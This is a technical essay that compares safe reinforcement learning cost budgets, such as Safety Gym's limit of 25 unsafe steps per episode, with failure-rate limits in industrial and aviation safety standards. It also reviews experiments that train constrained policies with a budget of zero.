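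The targets are averages, as cost budgets are. The FAA's figure is the expected number of failures over the life of every aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. The ISO 26262 hardware figure is an average over the system's working life, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). But unlike an ordinary cost budget, the FAA's target comes with a rule that restricts averaging when danger is concentrated in one part of a flight. Suppose pilots use a landing system only at the end of ten-hour flights. Averaging the risk over the whole flight would permit a catastrophic failure in one landing in $10^8$. The FAA instead applies the limit to each flight as if it lasted one hour, which permits one in $10^9$.

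### Random failures and design mistakes

A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks or wears out at an unpredictable time. Manufacturers have records of how often resistors, switches and valves fail, so engineers can calculate a failure rate for a new design. *In Compliance Magazine* gives the example of a warning lamp that stays dark if a resistor or a capacitor fails in a particular way, or if both bulbs burn out. The calculation combines the historical failure rates of the parts into a rate for the whole circuit.

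A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance. A bug in a program is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. A newly written program also has no historical failure rates. Lohn quotes two standards on the difficulty of estimating them. According to the US military's MIL-STD-882E, the failure probability of a software function is difficult to determine at best. According to the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers cannot quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures.

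Most of the numbers in the table cover fewer types of failure than they appear to. IEC counts failures from software and specification errors as dangerous failures, but Lundteigen cautions that the calculated rates leave out some types of failure. Pilz describes the IEC 62061 limits as limits on random hardware failures. ISO says the evaluation in the hardware part of ISO 26262 also concerns random hardware failures, and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the electronics do their job when they work as designed.

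Standards deal with design mistakes mainly by regulating how people work. A higher SIL brings stricter requirements for system architecture, programming methods, tools and procedures. HSE recommends a managed process from the first hazard analysis to the last modification, and backup systems that use different technology so that one mistake cannot defeat them all. In its version, called development assurance, the FAA expects manufacturers to check that their requirements are complete and correct, and then that the design meets them, because complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively. The FAA also says a calculated rate of $10^{-9}$ is not sufficient if experience shows the failure can occur.

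This approach grew out of a dispute in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays. Lundteigen writes that many engineers objected that software was harder to understand and could hide faults until some unusual condition triggered them. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, let them accept software without knowing its failure rate. The approach works best when engineers can trace each line of a program back to a requirement.

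### When no part is broken

*Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, by Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), examines chips that check whether a robot's planned movement would hit anything. Radiation can flip a stored bit, so that the chip approves a path through an obstacle and the robot collides with it. This random failure would look like bad judgement to a bystander. Engineers can estimate how often it happens and compare that rate with the SIL limits, which Shah and colleagues express as 10,000 failures per billion hours for SIL 1 and 10 for SIL 4. These limits apply to the robot's whole electronic system, so the chip can account for only part of the allowed failures.

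A learned policy could choose the same path with every bit intact and no failed part, so the hardware calculation does not include the collision. It is not the usual kind of design mistake either, since the team may have followed every required step. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue that any machine learning model trained on a finite set of examples can produce wrong outputs, even when the development process was sound. Engineers also struggle to trace such a mistake to a cause, and if they retrain the model to correct it, they have to validate the whole system again.

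They add that existing standards, as they read them, do not allow a software requirement that permits failure with a stated probability. On that reading, a cost budget of 25 would be unacceptable as a specification for safety software, and so would any other budget above zero.

Two newer automotive documents address the gap. ISO 21448 treats a wrong output from a working system as a performance limitation and requires manufacturers to look for the situations that trigger it and reduce the resulting risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, development, testing and monitoring in use. Neither document sets a universal hourly limit on wrong outputs, so manufacturers have to justify their own.

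Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest treating wrong outputs like component failures. A system could use three or more models, each with its own design, training data and development team, so that one model's mistake would not decide the outcome. The calculation would then resemble the one for the tank, including its assumption that failures are independent. That assumption is harder to defend here because a scene that causes an error in one model may well cause errors in the others.

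### Earlier attempts to apply these rates to machine learning

Lohn compared the SIL limits with the error rates of the best image classifiers of 2020. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their first guess was right in somewhat under 90% of cases, and their top five guesses included the correct label in well over 95%. Lohn placed both results in SIL 1, the lowest level for functions that act on demand, but only the top-five result meets that level's requirement of fewer than one failure in ten demands.

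The hourly comparison is much worse. A classifier that processes ten images per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Lohn calculated that it would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to reach even $10^{-3}$ failures per hour, the least strict level in aviation. SIL 1 is a hundred times stricter and would allow one error in 3.6 billion images. Both figures exaggerate the problem because they count every wrong label as a dangerous failure, even a harmless one such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. Lohn acknowledges that a system can be more reliable than its parts.

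Some of the rates in Lohn's table need correcting. It gives only the upper limit of each SIL's band. It lists ASIL A at $10^{-6}$ per hour, but ISO 26262 sets no hourly hardware target for that grade. It also assigns failure rates to the software levels of DO-178C, although the FAA attaches those rates to failure conditions. A software level determines how much development and checking work the manufacturer must do. Lohn concedes that reading the grades as failure rates does the standards a disservice, and offers the table as a rough guide for AI designers.

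Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, use similar figures to argue that test images cannot establish whether a classifier is safe enough. They also give only the upper limit of each SIL and describe a SIL as a property of a part. They write that each key component of an aircraft must fail less than once in $10^9$ flight hours, but that limit applies to catastrophic failure conditions, and the components involved can fail far more often. Their statement that road vehicles should fail no more than $10^{-8}$ times per driving hour is also too broad. That limit covers random hardware failures that violate one of the car's most critical safety goals, and harmless breakdowns may be much more frequent.

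Even with these corrections, the classifiers in both papers fall short, because they were wrong on at least one image in a hundred. The corrections matter more for stating what a classifier would have to achieve. Goldman and Tsotsos imagine a car with an acceptable failure rate of one in $10^9$ images, which is the same number as the aviation limit but per image instead of per hour. At ten images per second, that is $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ failures per hour, or about one every three years of continuous driving, which is too frequent even for SIL 1.

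## How many orders of magnitude separate the two

The budget of 25 is in steps per episode and a SIL limit is in failures per hour, so we need to know how long a step lasts to compare them.

### From an episode to an hour

The GitHub user zifanwu (2024) published a copy of the Safety Gym code in *CAL*, alongside a newer algorithm. By default, an episode has 1,000 control steps, each simulated in 10 smaller physics steps. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Safety Gym, makes a physics step 0.002 seconds long unless a robot's own file changes it. At that default, a control step lasts 0.02 seconds and an episode lasts 20 seconds. If a file changes the setting, the hourly figures below change in proportion.

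A step of 0.02 seconds is ordinary for a simulated robot. The policies for all four robots in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) choose an action every 0.02 seconds, and one of the simulations divides that interval into 10 physics steps of 0.002 seconds.

An hour contains 180 episodes of 20 seconds, so a policy that exactly meets the budget accumulates

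$$25 \;\tfrac{\text{units}}{\text{episode}} \times 180 \;\tfrac{\text{episodes}}{\text{hour}} = 4{,}500 \;\tfrac{\text{units}}{\text{hour}}$$

Suppose for now that every unit of cost is a dangerous failure. SIL 4 allows fewer than $10^{-8}$ of these per hour and SIL 1 allows fewer than $10^{-5}$, which gives the ratios

$$\frac{4{,}500}{10^{-8}} = 4.5 \times 10^{11} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4{,}500}{10^{-5}} = 4.5 \times 10^{8}$$

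The budget is therefore almost twelve orders of magnitude looser than SIL 4 and almost nine looser than SIL 1.

The conversion also works in reverse. An episode is 1/180 of an hour, so the SIL 4 limit becomes

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{180} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-11} \;\text{failures per episode}$$

A cost budget as strict as SIL 4 would be 0.000000000056 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25, or one unsafe step in 18 billion episodes. For SIL 1, it would be one in 18 million. The point robot's entire training run in Safety Gym is 10 million steps, which is 10,000 episodes or about 56 hours of simulated time.

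The budget and the failure rate must be converted to the same unit of time before they are compared. Dividing 0.025 per step by $10^{-8}$ per hour gives 2.5 million, which understates the gap by a factor of 180,000, the number of steps in an hour.

The number of unsafe steps per hour also depends on the length of the simulator's time step. If a designer halves the step and the robot moves exactly as before, the number doubles, although the robot still spends 2.5% of its time, or 90 seconds of every hour, in danger.

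### Counting entries instead of steps

An engineer investigating an accident would count a drive through a danger zone as one event, however many actions the computer chose during it. The default hazard in the code has a radius of 0.3 metres. A robot that crosses the middle of it at 1.2 metres per second is inside for half a second, or 25 steps, which would use up the whole budget for the episode.

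Under the default settings, the robot incurs a cost for touching a vase and also for every step in which a vase is moving. If a single knock sends a vase sliding, the cost therefore keeps rising after the robot stops touching the vase.

At 90 unsafe seconds per hour, the number of events depends on how long each one lasts:

$$\text{events per hour} = \frac{90}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average length of an unsafe stretch in seconds. With half-second crossings there are 180 events an hour, which reduces the ratio to SIL 4 by a factor of 25, to $1.8 \times 10^{10}$.

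The robot that spends one episode in forty entirely inside a zone has only 4.5 events an hour, each lasting 20 seconds. Counting events makes it look 40 times safer than a robot that crosses a zone for half a second in every episode, although both spend the same amount of time in danger. Event counts suit a zone at the top of a staircase, where entering does the damage, but the time spent inside matters more in a cloud of toxic gas.

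### Longer steps

Some simulations use steps longer than 0.02 seconds. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lengthened Safety Gym's simulation step and shortened its episodes to save computing time, so Safety Gym results from different papers are not all on the same time scale. The surgical tasks in *LapGym* (2023) use steps of 0.1 seconds. The simulated Husky ground robot in *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) normally runs at 0.2 seconds per step. At that rate, a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps permits 450 cost units an hour, and the ratio to SIL 4 falls to $4.5 \times 10^{10}$.

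The Husky experiments also show why a lower count need not mean a safer robot. The robot did noticeably worse when its policies ran at 0.2 seconds per step than at 0.02. The researchers attribute its higher crash rate to skidding, which a policy can correct more quickly if it acts more often. Longer steps can therefore lower the cost per hour that a budget allows while making the robot crash more.

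This correction also overlaps with counting entries into a hazard. A robot takes the same time to cross a hazard however often it chooses an action, so the length of a step cancels out once we count entries and measure time in seconds.

Shorter steps widen the gap. At the CRAX point robot's 0.008 seconds per step, a budget of 25 units per 1,000 steps permits 11,250 units an hour.

### Crowded arenas

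Benchmark designers put hazards where the robot is likely to meet them. Ray and colleagues describe their harder arenas as "very dense in unsafe elements", whereas a real warehouse would presumably have a safer layout for its robots.

The Safety Gym code includes reference scores that give some idea of how crowding affects cost. With the point robot, plain PPO averages 53 units of cost per episode on the easier goal task and 197 on the more crowded version, 3.7 times as much. In the button tasks, the more crowded version raises the cost by only 5 to 11%. Cost does not rise in proportion to the number of hazards, and we cannot use these scores to predict what the same policy would do in a warehouse.

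Even if a real floor led to only one hundredth as many entries, the policy would accumulate 45 units an hour, and the ratio would be $4.5 \times 10^{9}$.

That reduction applies to a policy trained in a crowded arena and then moved to an emptier one. It does not lower the budget, so a new policy trained in the emptier arena with the same budget of 25 may still use all of it, for example by driving straight through the few remaining hazards.

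### Entries that hurt nobody

Most entries into a danger zone may be harmless. If only one unsafe step in a million led to harm, the ratio would fall by six orders of magnitude to $4.5 \times 10^{5}$, so this correction can change the ratio more than any of the others. It also has the least evidence. A Safety Gym hazard is a circle with no physical effect, so no experiment in the simulator could measure what share of entries would injure someone.

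A dangerous failure of the blade's interlock does not necessarily injure anyone either, and the engineers already allowed for how often people lift the cover when they chose SIL 2. If a designer discounts the robot's entries because the floor is usually empty, the fair comparison for the discounted figure is with a limit on injuries. Comparing it with a SIL limit may allow for the empty floor twice.

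### Other protective layers

A real plant rarely relies on its controller alone. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), for example, a safety shield runs 250 times a second alongside a learned policy. If a protective layer missed one in every 1,000 unsafe steps, the ratio would fall by three orders of magnitude, to $4.5 \times 10^{8}$.

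That calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a layer can also break and stay broken. At 180 entries an hour, the robot would enter another zone about 20 seconds after the layer broke, long before a routine inspection. The rate of unprotected entries would then depend almost entirely on how often the layer breaks. An emergency stop that met SIL 4 could close the whole gap by itself, but it would do so equally well for a policy with a cost of 25 or 250, so the improvement would not come from the policy.

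Choosing SIL 1 as the comparison can already account for another layer of protection. Its limit of $10^{-5}$ per hour is also HSE's limit for an ordinary control system. If a comparison uses SIL 1 because other equipment will handle the rest of the risk, subtracting another three orders of magnitude for that equipment would count it twice.

### The corrections together

The ratios in the table are to the SIL 4 limit. For SIL 1 they would be 1,000 times smaller.

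| Correction | Assumption | Orders of magnitude removed | Ratio that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every unsafe step is a dangerous failure | 0 | $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Longer steps | 0.2 seconds each | 1 | $4.5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Entries instead of steps | 25 steps per entry | 1.4 | $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Fewer hazards | One hundredth as many entries | 2 | $4.5 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Protective layer | Misses 1 in 1,000 | 3 | $4.5 \times 10^{8}$ |
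| Harmless events | 1 in 1,000,000 causes harm | 6 | $4.5 \times 10^{5}$ |
| Entries and fewer hazards | As above | 3.4 | $1.8 \times 10^{8}$ |
| Entries, fewer hazards and protective layer | As above | 6.4 | $1.8 \times 10^{5}$ |
| The same, with some events harmless | 1 in 1,000 causes harm | 9.4 | 180 |
| The same, with nearly all events harmless | 1 in 1,000,000 causes harm | 12.4 | 0.18 |

The combined rows leave out longer steps because of the overlap with counting entries.

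In the last row, the robot causes harm at a lower rate than the limit on dangerous failures in SIL 4, the strictest grade in IEC 61508. A budget of 25 can therefore fall within that limit without any change to the policy. But almost half of the reduction comes from assuming that one entry in a million does harm, a round number that nobody has measured. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the robot exceeds the limit by a factor of 180.

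Multiplying the corrections also assumes that they are independent, which they may well not be. If the policy and the shield rely on the same camera, glare could make the policy enter a zone just when the shield cannot detect it. Designers also tend to mark zones as dangerous because people are there, so harm may be most likely in the zones that matter most.

### What the ratio does and does not establish

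The figure of 4,500 is many orders of magnitude larger than $10^{-8}$. This is true for any plausible step length, regardless of what a unit of cost means.

The budget counts unsafe steps and the SIL 4 limit counts dangerous failures, so a policy within budget is not necessarily 450 billion times as dangerous as a SIL 4 system. A robot could spend 90 seconds of every hour in wet patches and never endanger anyone.

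There is also no agreed way to convert one number into the other. Neither the benchmark papers nor the standards provide one, and the choice of method can decide whether a robot meets a standard. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode in which a robot trained with CRPO reaches 31 goals. Suppose a robot makes 31 trips in every episode and crosses one hazard per episode. If each trip counts as a demand, the robot fails on about 3% of demands, which is within the 10% limit for SIL 1. If each episode lasts 20 seconds, the same robot makes 180 crossings an hour, which is 18 million times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

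IEC 61508 applies limits per demand only to functions that act about once a year or less, which settles that question. The standard does not establish whether driving across a circle is a dangerous failure. Until someone makes the case that it is for a particular machine, meeting a budget of 25 is not evidence for any failure rate.

### Is the comparison fair?

The best argument against the comparison is that it treats the policy as a safety function. In Lundteigen's example of a pressurised tank, the pressure would exceed the design limit once in five years without a safety function. Engineers don't expect the ordinary controls to reach SIL 3, so they add a safety function to make up the difference. A robot's policy is arguably in the same position when an emergency stop guards the danger zone, so the SIL applies to the stop.

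This is a good reason not to quote the figure of $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ as a measure of danger. It also allows a fairer comparison of how often each system needs its safety equipment, though the gap is still large. The tank needs its safety function once in five years, or about $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ times per hour. A robot that crosses a hazard 180 times an hour needs its emergency stop about eight million times as often. Even if workers lift the cover of the rotating blade once a day, the robot's stop has to act more than 4,000 times as often as the blade's interlock.

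The case for the comparison starts from the view of Ray and colleagues that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. If they are right, each unit of cost carries some risk, and a designer can ask how small that risk must be. At 180 entries an hour, a designer who relies on the policy alone and wants to meet SIL 4 has to justify the claim that at most one entry in 18 billion would be a dangerous failure. For SIL 1, the limit is one in 18 million.

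The same division gives a required risk reduction of 2,000 for the tank and 18 billion for this robot. This ratio is the amount of risk reduction that safeguards other than the policy have to provide. The policy could provide some of it by entering zones less often, but it would have to improve a great deal to make a noticeable difference. Limits per demand start to apply once demands fall to about one a year. For a robot that runs continuously and spends 25 steps on each crossing, one entry a year corresponds to a cost budget of about 0.000016 per episode.

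## What happens when training is given a budget of zero

The simplest way to ask for a policy with no violations is to set $d = 0$, which usually means changing one number. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) did this with ten existing algorithms. When a robot had to drive between goals in a cluttered arena, the safest of the ten still had a violation in roughly one episode in nine, and it earned negative reward. Researchers designed these algorithms for positive budgets, and the two most common designs have different problems at zero.

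### A penalty that can only grow

With a zero budget, a Lagrangian algorithm's rule for adjusting its penalty weight $\lambda$ becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\hat{J}_C$$

With a budget of zero, $\lambda$ never falls, because the measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ is never negative. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and the latest batch has an average cost of 10. $\lambda$ then rises by 0.1, whereas with a budget of 25 it would fall by 0.15 and reward would count for more in the next update.

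Early in training, a robot moves more or less at random and hits many hazards, so the penalty $\lambda$ climbs quickly. Under an ordinary budget, $\lambda$ falls again as the robot learns to avoid them, but under a zero budget it stays high for the rest of training. Wagner and colleagues say that results then depend heavily on the starting value of $\lambda$. The robot behaves unsafely if that value is too small and stays too cautious if it is too large.

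Results can vary widely between runs, as they did in Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian had an average safety probability of 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across five runs that differed only in their random starting points. A spread that wide means some runs were almost always safe and others almost never were.

If no violation is acceptable, the penalty should arguably keep growing until the violations stop, but nothing lowers it if it grows too large. A penalty that can fall also has a drawback. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests that it helps explain why ordinary Lagrangian training swings back and forth across the budget. Once the policy is within budget, $\lambda$ drops, reward dominates the updates, and the policy exceeds the budget again.

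Some of the theory also stops applying at zero. Proofs for constrained methods often assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an average cost strictly below the budget. No policy has an average cost below zero, so the condition can't hold when $d = 0$. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, relies on this condition for an algorithm that it tests with a budget of 25.

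### A recovery step with no end

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two policies choose actions with identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. The policies within a distance $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region. CPO picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those in the trust region that meet the budget. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which picks the one with the lowest cost regardless of reward.

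Recovery ends once the cost is down to 25 if the budget is 25, but with a budget of zero it ends only when a policy with no violations is within reach. Wagner and colleagues give a small, abstract example in which that never happens. We can picture it as a robot at a doorway. The robot can enter a room and earn a reward of 1, or stay outside and earn nothing. Inside the room, one action causes a violation and the other is harmless. The best policy is to enter and always choose the harmless action.

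Let $p$ be the probability that the robot enters the room and $q$ the probability that it chooses the unsafe action once inside. If we ignore discounting and count each violation as 1, the expected cost is $pq$ and the expected reward is $p$. The robot can reduce the cost by choosing the unsafe action less often, which lowers $q$, or by entering less often, which lowers $p$, and doing both gives the largest immediate reduction.

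Suppose $p$ and $q$ both start at 50%, so the cost is 0.25, and the trust region is wide enough for one update to reduce the cost to about 0.15. CPO does this by lowering $p$ to about 43% and $q$ to about 35%. The update makes the robot safer, partly by sacrificing some of its reward.

Later updates never restore that reward. If an update raised $p$, another policy with the same new $q$ and the old $p$ would have a lower cost and be closer to the current policy, so the recovery step would have produced that policy instead. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the current policy sometimes takes, so $q$ can shrink towards zero but can't reach it, and the recovery steps never stop. The expected reward therefore never rises above the initial 0.5, although a perfectly safe policy would earn 1.

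The example has no noise or estimation error, so the update rule alone causes the problem. Wagner and colleagues found signs of the same problem in simulated robots by measuring the angle between each policy update and the direction that would raise reward fastest. For CPO, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates left reward roughly unchanged or reduced it.

### Demanding only part of the available reduction

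Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for less at each update. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy, $J_r$ and $J_c$ the expected reward and cost, and $c_k^*$ the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. The next policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \quad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

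The update must achieve a fraction $\beta$, called the safety bias, of the largest available cost reduction. With $\beta = 1$, the rule is again CPO with a zero budget. Wagner and colleagues used $\beta = 0.75$.

In the doorway example, the cost can fall by at most 0.10, so SB-TRPO requires a reduction of 0.075, to 0.175. Raising $p$ to 53% and lowering $q$ to 33% achieves this within the same trust region, so the robot enters the room more often and behaves better in it.

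Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so the practical algorithm computes two steps, one that raises the estimated reward fastest and one that lowers the estimated cost fastest. It then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to achieve the required drop in cost. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4. A safety bias of 0.75 then requires a drop of 3, which is 75% of 4, so the mixture is 80% cost step and 20% reward step.

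Two theorems support the method. The first assumes a finite number of states and actions and an exact solution at every update. Under these assumptions, cost converges to the lowest achievable level, and if $\beta$ is below 1, reward converges to the highest value possible at that level. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot use it to calculate how many updates it takes before violations are as rare as one in a million episodes.

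The second theorem covers the practical version and assumes exact gradients and sufficiently small steps. Under these assumptions, every update lowers cost unless the cost gradient is zero. Reward does not fall if $\beta$ is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero and the cost step does not oppose the reward gradient. Neither theorem guarantees the results below, because the robots in the experiments have continuous positions and speeds, and the algorithm estimates its gradients from a small batch of episodes.

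### Seven tasks with no violations allowed

Wagner and colleagues used the most cluttered versions (level 2) of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: driving in circles inside a boundary, pushing a box and reaching goals. They added two speed-limit tasks, one for the hopper and one for a swimming robot. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps, in 1,000 batches of 20,000, and repeated every run five times. They gave all ten existing algorithms a budget of zero.

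The results also include "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table lists safety probability and then safe reward for SB-TRPO and three of the ten other methods.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99 / 7.5 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 11 | 0.86 / 7.5 |
| Point Push | 0.79 / 0.33 | 0.77 / −1.2 | 0.78 / −0.49 | 0.59 / −0.29 |
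| Car Push | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.93 / −1.3 | 0.89 / −0.19 | 0.65 / −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 / 1.6 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 0.66 / 1.4 | 0.82 / −0.73 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 / 860 | 1.0 / 880 | 0.60 / 72 | 0.58 / 510 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 / 48 | 0.99 / −3.8 | 0.33 / 1.3 | 0.57 / 18 |

SB-TRPO is the only one of these four with a positive safe reward and a safety probability above 0.6 on every task. CPO is safer on the two goal tasks, but its negative reward means the robot tended to end up further from the goals. In Wagner and colleagues' videos, CPO's car avoids the part of the arena where the goals are, and on Car Circle it moves back and forth near the centre instead of circling.

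SB-TRPO does not do better on every task. On Hopper Velocity, CPO got slightly more reward and recorded no cost, while SB-TRPO's average cost was tiny but not zero. CPO can therefore succeed with a zero budget on some tasks. The hopping robot can obey a speed limit fairly directly by slowing down a little, whereas a robot in a cluttered arena has to learn a route.

The goal tasks matter most for the comparison with engineering standards, and the results there are poor. SB-TRPO's average cost was 18 on both tasks, so its policies would pass the usual budget of 25, but about a third of their episodes contained a violation. Those episodes therefore averaged more than 50 units of cost each. At 20 seconds per episode, the point robot would have about 58 episodes per hour that contain a violation.

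Even the most cautious policies had violations. The highest safety probabilities on the goal tasks were 0.88 and 0.89, both from C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that earned less reward than CPO itself. A robot that never moved should have a safety probability of 1, since the hazards and vases in these tasks do not move by themselves.

Random noise in the policies is probably part of the explanation. The network outputs an average action and the policy adds noise from a bell curve, so every action remains possible. The noise is as large beside a hazard as in open space. Wagner and colleagues took their scores from the last 50 episodes of training, when the noise was still present.

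The comparison may also favor SB-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues chose its safety bias after trying values between 0.6 and 0.9, but they ran the other algorithms with their software library's default settings and changed only the budget. Settings that work well with a budget of 25 may work badly with a budget of zero, and some of the ten might do better after tuning.

### The same algorithms with a budget of 15

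Wagner and colleagues then retrained four of the algorithms on four tasks with a budget of 15. The table shows the results for CPO and C-TRPO on three of those tasks, again with safety probability first and safe reward second.

| Task and algorithm | Budget of 0 | Budget of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, CPO | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 8.3 |
| Car Circle, C-TRPO | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 11 |
| Point Goal, CPO | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.69 / 0.29 |
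| Point Goal, C-TRPO | 0.88 / −2.2 | 0.66 / 1.2 |
| Swimmer Velocity, CPO | 0.99 / −3.8 | 0.001 / 0.0014 |
| Swimmer Velocity, C-TRPO | 0.97 / −18 | 0.009 / 0.05 |

The swimmer shows most clearly what a positive budget permits. With a budget of zero, CPO's swimmer finished 99% of its episodes without a violation. With a budget of 15, it finished about one in a thousand. The likely reason is that the robot can break the speed limit for a few steps in every episode and still meet the budget. (Its safe reward is close to zero by construction, because nearly every episode counts as nothing.)

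In Wagner and colleagues' results for Car Circle, the larger budget raised CPO's safe reward from about 1 to 8 and C-TRPO's from about half a point to 11. This contradicts part of their conclusion that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the larger budget made the algorithms less safe without substantially improving reward. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a budget of 15 came close to SB-TRPO, with a safety probability of 0.66 against 0.68 and a safe reward of 1.2 against 1.6. A small positive budget can evidently free CPO-style algorithms from endless recovery, but the budget needed differs between tasks. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs about 17 units of tolerated cost on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the circle and velocity tasks.

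### Other tests with a target of zero

Default settings are less likely to explain the results of an earlier and broader test. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the target cost to zero for seven safe algorithms on a benchmark with eight kinds of robot, including a drone and two robot arms. They tuned the settings specific to each algorithm, such as how fast a Lagrangian penalty changes. CPO, the related PCPO and the Lagrangian methods all reduced cost compared with an algorithm that ignores it, but Zhao and colleagues report that these algorithms still had difficulty reaching zero violations.

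The Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but lost the most reward, especially on robots with many joints. CPO and PCPO kept their reward close to that of the unconstrained algorithm, but they did not learn to be safe on complicated robots. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, which used different tasks and software, CPO had nearly the opposite problem and was too cautious.

Two of the seven algorithms correct each action after the policy proposes it. They reduced cost more than the others on simple robots but did badly on complicated ones. One of them assumes that cost changes linearly with the action, which worked for the drone and the three-jointed arm but failed for a four-legged "ant".

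In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aimed for zero cost on six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving in traffic. They argue that a budget for the whole episode works poorly for this, because a single mistake among thousands of steps exceeds it, and it is then hard to identify which action was responsible. Their ordinary Lagrangian method was unsafe in 0.03% of steps when balancing a pole, 1.9% in traffic and 27% when an ant had to obey a speed limit. By comparison, a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps allows 2.5%.

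Some researchers drop the budget altogether. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which every violation, starting with the first, reduces the value of everything that comes after it. With the setting they used for simulated walking, one unit of cost multiplies all later reward by 0.82, and 25 units multiply it by 0.007. Their navigation results do not show how close the method gets to zero cost, because they judged those results against a limit of 25. One of their algorithms ended with an average cost of 23.3 on an easier version of the Point Goal task, after 3 million steps. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method provides no hard guarantee of safety.

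### Why learning stalls as violations become rare

A learning algorithm finds out about danger from violations, so it has less to learn from as it improves. In Wagner and colleagues' navigation tasks, each batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes. If one episode in a thousand has a violation, a violation turns up on average once in 50 batches. In the other 49, every episode has a cost of zero, so a robot that passes within a centimetre of a hazard looks as safe as one that keeps well away.

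We can put a number on how little the data reveal. If each of $n$ episodes has a violation with a small probability $p$, the expected count is $np$ and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error of an estimate of $p$ is the second divided by the first:

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

A full run of 20 million steps has 20,000 episodes, which gives these figures:

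| Episodes with a violation | Expected in a batch of 20 | Expected in a whole run | Relative error over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 22% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 700% |

When violations occur in fewer than about one in 20,000 episodes, a typical training run contains none, and the algorithm has almost nothing to distinguish a good policy from a better one. The literal conversion of SIL 1 in the previous section allowed one unsafe step in 18 million episodes, the length of 900 of these runs, and SIL 4 would allow one in 900,000 runs.

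The last column is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the policy stays the same for the whole run and that the algorithm can use all the data at once. SB-TRPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian estimate each update from the latest batch alone, and at a rate of one violation per thousand episodes, the relative error for one batch is about 700%. Algorithms that store and reuse old episodes have more data to work with, but those episodes come from earlier policies that made different mistakes.

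The direction of an update is hard to estimate for the same reason as $p$. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes this argument for self-driving cars. Most driving is uneventful and contributes almost nothing to the part of the gradient that concerns safety, so the estimate depends on a few crashes and near misses and varies enormously from one batch to the next.

Batches without violations can undo earlier progress. When SB-TRPO estimates that the cost gradient is zero, it concentrates on reward. That is sensible if the policy is safe, but a policy with a violation in one episode in a thousand produces the same estimate in 98% of batches. Each of those updates may move the robot's path a little closer to the hazards. On Car Circle, Wagner and colleagues saw policies reach a cost near zero and then temporarily become unsafe again. They attribute this to the fact that the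 update doesn't measure how far the robot is from danger.

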